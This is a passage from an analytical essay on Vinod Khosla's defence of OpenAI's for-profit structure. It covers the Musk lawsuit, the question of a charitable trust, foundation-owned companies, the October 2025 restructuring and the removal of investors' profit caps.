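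Musk knew that the subsidiary existed, because he asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had "no financial interest" in it. OpenAI says he also turned down several offers of shares over the years. The U.S. District Court found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the profit cap or that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its assets. OpenAI's announcement did disclose the 100-fold cap for first-round investors, so Musk could have learned about that cap in 2019. His claim that he did not know enough is stronger for the transfer of staff and intellectual property.

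Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also saw a possible conflict with the donors' wishes early on. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned from the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit business on top of it.

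By September 2020 Musk was complaining publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He testified that Altman later reassured him, but the jury found that he had sued too late.

### Why the broken pledge does not settle the case

The documents support Khosla on the unpaid pledge and on Musk's demand for control. Khosla's claims about Musk's bruised ego and the lawsuit's purpose are inferences. Altman made a similar inference when he told the jury that Musk was acting out of "jealousy". Musk's refusal of shares suggests that he did not simply want a financial stake, but he could have refused them because he objected to the for-profit on principle or because he would accept nothing less than control.

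None of this establishes whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers treated this as the central question in March 2025. Under California law, a charitable trust requires an intention to create it, property to put in it and a charitable purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not qualify, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he gave his money on the terms that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source.

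Musk admitted at trial that he had no contract setting terms for his gifts, and relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that no testimony or document showed any restriction on the gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. This answers Musk's claim much better than the missing $900 million does. Any trust would cover the $38 million he gave, and OpenAI would have to respect its terms even if he had promised more. If he attached no such terms, his claim would have failed even if he had paid the full billion.

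## Did the for-profit structure serve the mission or abandon it?

Even if Musk's gifts came without conditions, OpenAI could still have failed its own mission. Khosla argued in his March 2024 thread that creating a subsidiary for investors was "the only way to keep the non-profit mission". This argument defends what OpenAI did in 2019. The October 2025 restructuring, which removed the limits on investors' returns, needs a separate justification, and Khosla has said much less about it.

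### The "only way" argument

According to Gairola's report, Khosla reasoned that the models that might lead to AGI are so expensive that OpenAI needed money on the scale that venture investors provide. He thought donors would not give that much and investors would do so only for a chance of profit. By his reasoning, a subsidiary under the nonprofit's control could offer investors that chance while the nonprofit kept its purpose.

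The sums support Khosla. Donors gave OpenAI about $133 million in its first five years, and Microsoft later invested roughly a hundred times as much. Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that when Altman went looking for money, "There was no other source." He also ruled out governments as funders of AI on this scale, telling Albergotti in October 2024 that such risks are "best done by capitalists" because governments move too slowly and cannot match AI engineers' salaries.

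But the argument works only if OpenAI had to build the most advanced AI itself. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, whoever builds it. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does, and to start helping that project. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three campaigners against the restructuring, points out that the mission might therefore sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. A smaller nonprofit could have done safety research or pressed for regulation on donations alone.

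Khosla can reasonably reply that technical leadership is also one of the Charter's principles, and that a laboratory far behind Google would have had little say over how others built AGI. He invested because he wanted a second serious AI effort in the West. The subsidiary was probably OpenAI's only realistic way to stay at the frontier, but that is a narrower claim than the one he made.

### Companies that foundations own

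Khosla's second argument was that OpenAI's arrangement is ordinary. He listed 14 businesses that he said nonprofits own in whole or in part, including Rolex, Lego, Tata and Hershey. Not all of them fit. At Heineken, for example, the founding family is in control rather than a charity. But several do fit, and they differ in useful ways.

- **Bosch.** A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the German engineering company and receives dividends on those shares, but it has no votes. A separate trust holds about 93% of the votes. The founder's heirs transferred most of the family's shares to the charity in the 1960s.
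- **Novo Nordisk.** A Danish foundation controls the drugmaker through a holding company with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. Other shareholders own the rest and receive most of the dividends. The foundation took its present form in 1989, when two insulin producers with foundations of their own merged.
- **Mozilla.** The nonprofit behind the Firefox browser set up a taxable company in 2005 and still owns all of it. The company has lived mainly on payments from search engines, so it has never had to promise outside investors a share of its profits.

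These examples show that a nonprofit can lawfully own a large business and keep control with a minority of the shares. Novo Nordisk is the closest match for OpenAI's structure since October 2025, because its foundation also holds about a quarter of the shares and outside investors' returns are uncapped.

Khosla's three foundation examples do not settle whether a charity may hand later gains to investors. Bosch's private owners gave their shares to a charity, whereas OpenAI began as a charity, moved staff and intellectual property into a company, and sold investors a claim on the company's profits. OpenAI's 2020 certificate of incorporation, read out in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, states that the nonprofit's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and bars any private person from benefiting from its assets. A charity with such a clause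 can still sell what it owns, but it should get fair value in return. Khosla's comparison does not show what a fair price would be, because none of the three foundations had promised the public all profits above a fixed limit and then given up the right to them.

### Musk's case against the company

Musk testified that his own companies are all for-profit and "socially beneficial", and he did not argue that for-profit companies are bad for the world. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his objection to OpenAI's subsidiary depended on how high the cap on investors' returns was. If the cap is "super high", he said, the company is "really a for-profit at that point".

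The first investors' hundredfold cap fits that description well. But OpenAI set lower caps for later investors, so the size of the business under the nonprofit gave Musk's lawyers a stronger argument than the height of the cap. According to Law360, they argued that $13 billion of deals with Microsoft stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources while Brockman obtained a stake worth $30 billion. Before the restructuring, Microsoft reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. The nonprofit's direct stake was reportedly about 2%, although it also had the right to everything above the caps.

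On this view, the nonprofit kept its legal powers but lost the practical ability to use them. The best evidence is from November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, as they had every right to do, and he was back within days. Musk's lawyers stressed Microsoft's role in his return. Most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave, but whichever pressure mattered more, the board could not uphold its decision.

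OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion by the time of the trial, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. This is a good answer to the claim that the company had stripped the charity of its assets, but a weaker one to the claim about control, because a wealthy nonprofit can still be unable to restrain the company.

Sam Brunson, the nonprofit law professor, doubted that Musk's complaint fitted nonprofit law. He told Lichtenberg that OpenAI's nonprofit still exists and keeps the upside from its subsidiary. He thought fraud would be hard to prove without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary. His point about the upside was only partly true when he made it in April 2026, because the nonprofit had exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for a minority of the shares six months earlier.

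Unhappy donors can usually only stop giving, but state attorneys general enforce a charity's duty to its mission on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had the power to challenge its restructuring.

### What changed in October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed that the for-profit company run the whole business, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that would fund health care, education and science. After nearly a year of talks, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a different plan, subject to 20 conditions. The table is based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

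| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors; can block releases on safety grounds |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
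| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held 26% of the company at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares, with no limit on what a share can earn.

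The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months without the Foundation. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to be voted in favor, which was unlikely in October 2025. Such a removal becomes more likely each time OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks.

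A more immediate weakness is that the two boards were almost identical. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI committed to having one more director serve on only one board within a year. Directors who serve on both owe the Foundation loyalty to the mission, but when they act for the company, they must also weigh shareholders' interests on most matters.

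Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But in November 2025 the committee had four part-time directors and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours, and Whitmer worried that they would struggle to block a product worth billions.

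The nonprofit also lost its exclusive claim on AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified.

### A better deal than the first plan, and a costly one

Critics of the restructuring reached a similarly mixed verdict. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. Whitmer, one of its signatories, called it "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Obsolete, the newsletter of a journalist who had followed the dispute for a year, judged it a relative win on governance and "an enormous loss on the profit caps". Because these writers had opposed the restructuring, their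 praise for the safety conditions is more credible than OpenAI's.

How much the nonprofit loses financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, it would have received little of the returns until investors and employees reached their caps, and everything after that. Under the new one, it receives about a quarter from the start. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders can't calculate the difference exactly, but hypothetical figures can show how the trade-off works.

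Suppose the caps had allowed investors and employees to take at most $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually produced $1 trillion of profit, the new structure would be far better for the nonprofit, which would get about $260 billion instead of very little. The two structures would pay about the same at $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but its 26% would bring only $1.3 trillion. (This ignores its small direct stake under the old terms and any later dilution under the new ones.)

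The Foundation would recover part of that difference through a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was valued at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing. The warrant would therefore pay out only if the company were worth more than $5 trillion, or even more if it issues new shares. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the target rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might need caution.

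The board argues that the exchange gives the nonprofit money early. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced that it would commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Early funding is an advantage because money that comes only after AGI cannot help anyone prepare for it. According to 80,000 Hours, financial advisers hired by the attorneys general also found the terms fair to the nonprofit.

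Others think the price was much too low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Obsolete quotes, argued that the nonprofit should have received 20–40% of the shares for its control of the company alone, before any payment for the lost profits. His argument is weaker than it looks, since the Foundation gave up only part of its control. But it is fair to say that the nonprofit sold the public's claim on OpenAI's profits in the case of extreme success, which the caps were designed for. Altman had once said that if OpenAI captured all future value, it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have it.

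### Khosla on removing the caps

In October 2024, as OpenAI was considering the change, Albergotti asked Khosla whether he had expected it. "Look, it works the current way," Khosla replied. He called the existing structure "more constrained" and said that "nobody anticipated needing money at this scale", which required access to traditional markets. He added that nobody had anticipated such rapid revenue growth either.

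In 2017 the founders foresaw that OpenAI would need billions of dollars, and Khosla credited Musk in his thread with pressing the point. But Khosla is right that OpenAI came to need more than they had forecast. By October 2025 it expected to spend $115 billion more than it took in through 2029, according to Obsolete.

The caps on investors' returns may not have limited OpenAI's fundraising. Khosla himself accepted a cap in 2019, when OpenAI had no product. He told Obvious, another venture firm, that he had figured "somehow we'd make a return" if the technology made a profit. In the October 2024 interview where he called the structure constrained, he also said that investors were offering OpenAI more money than it wanted to take. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds".

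However, Zingales's figure applied only to the first round. An investor who bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion with, say, a fivefold cap would have reached the cap at a valuation of about $785 billion, which OpenAI passed within two years. Later investors also made their money conditional on a new structure. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion without one. So the eager demand Khosla described may have come partly from investors who expected the caps to be removed. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. OpenAI had an interest in making that claim, which concerns control more than caps.

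Altman gave a different reason for removing the caps in May 2025. He said they had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If competition keeps profits down, though, a high cap rarely takes effect and costs investors little. Obsolete concluded that investors would fight to remove the caps only if they saw a real chance of reaching them. That inference is persuasive for the first investors, whose returns were capped at a hundred times their investment.

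Khosla did not address these arguments in the interviews where he discussed OpenAI most fully. In March 2026 he described OpenAI to Fortune as "the public benefit company it is now", but he did not mention the caps or what the nonprofit had received for them. That legal status does little to support his case, because a public benefit corporation may pay its shareholders as much as any other company. His defence of removing the caps is therefore weak. It shows why OpenAI wanted more capital, but not why the public should have given up its claim so that OpenAI could raise it.

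Khosla defended Altman's motives, saying that Altman had "great values" and had taken no equity in OpenAI despite many chances. Not taking equity is some evidence that Altman was not after a share of the profits, but Musk's lawyers showed that Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies that had made deals with OpenAI, according to Law360.

### What Khosla's firm stood to gain

The old terms capped Khosla Ventures' return on its first $50 million at $5 billion. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, any stake above about 0.6% was worth more than that. A 1% stake, for example, would have been worth about $8.5 billion, $3.5 billion above the cap. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a higher valuation in November, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%.

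Khosla Ventures' current stake is not public. It began at 5%, according to a report in The Information cited by Fortune (2023), and later funding rounds have reduced it. The firm partly offset that reduction with a new investment in the October 2024 round, which Bergman reported in *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures may be ...*. A table of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated in spring 2026 is poor evidence of the stake because it was labeled estimated and "not an official disclosure", according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026).

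At a valuation of $852 billion, the original 5% stake would be worth more than the old $5 billion cap unless it had shrunk by about 88%. So many large funding rounds could have diluted it that much, and OpenAI may have given capped investors fewer shares when it converted their stakes, so it is uncertain whether Khosla's firm has already gained from the end of the caps. But the firm's first investment can now earn more than $5 billion if OpenAI keeps growing, and under the 2019 terms the excess would have gone to the nonprofit.
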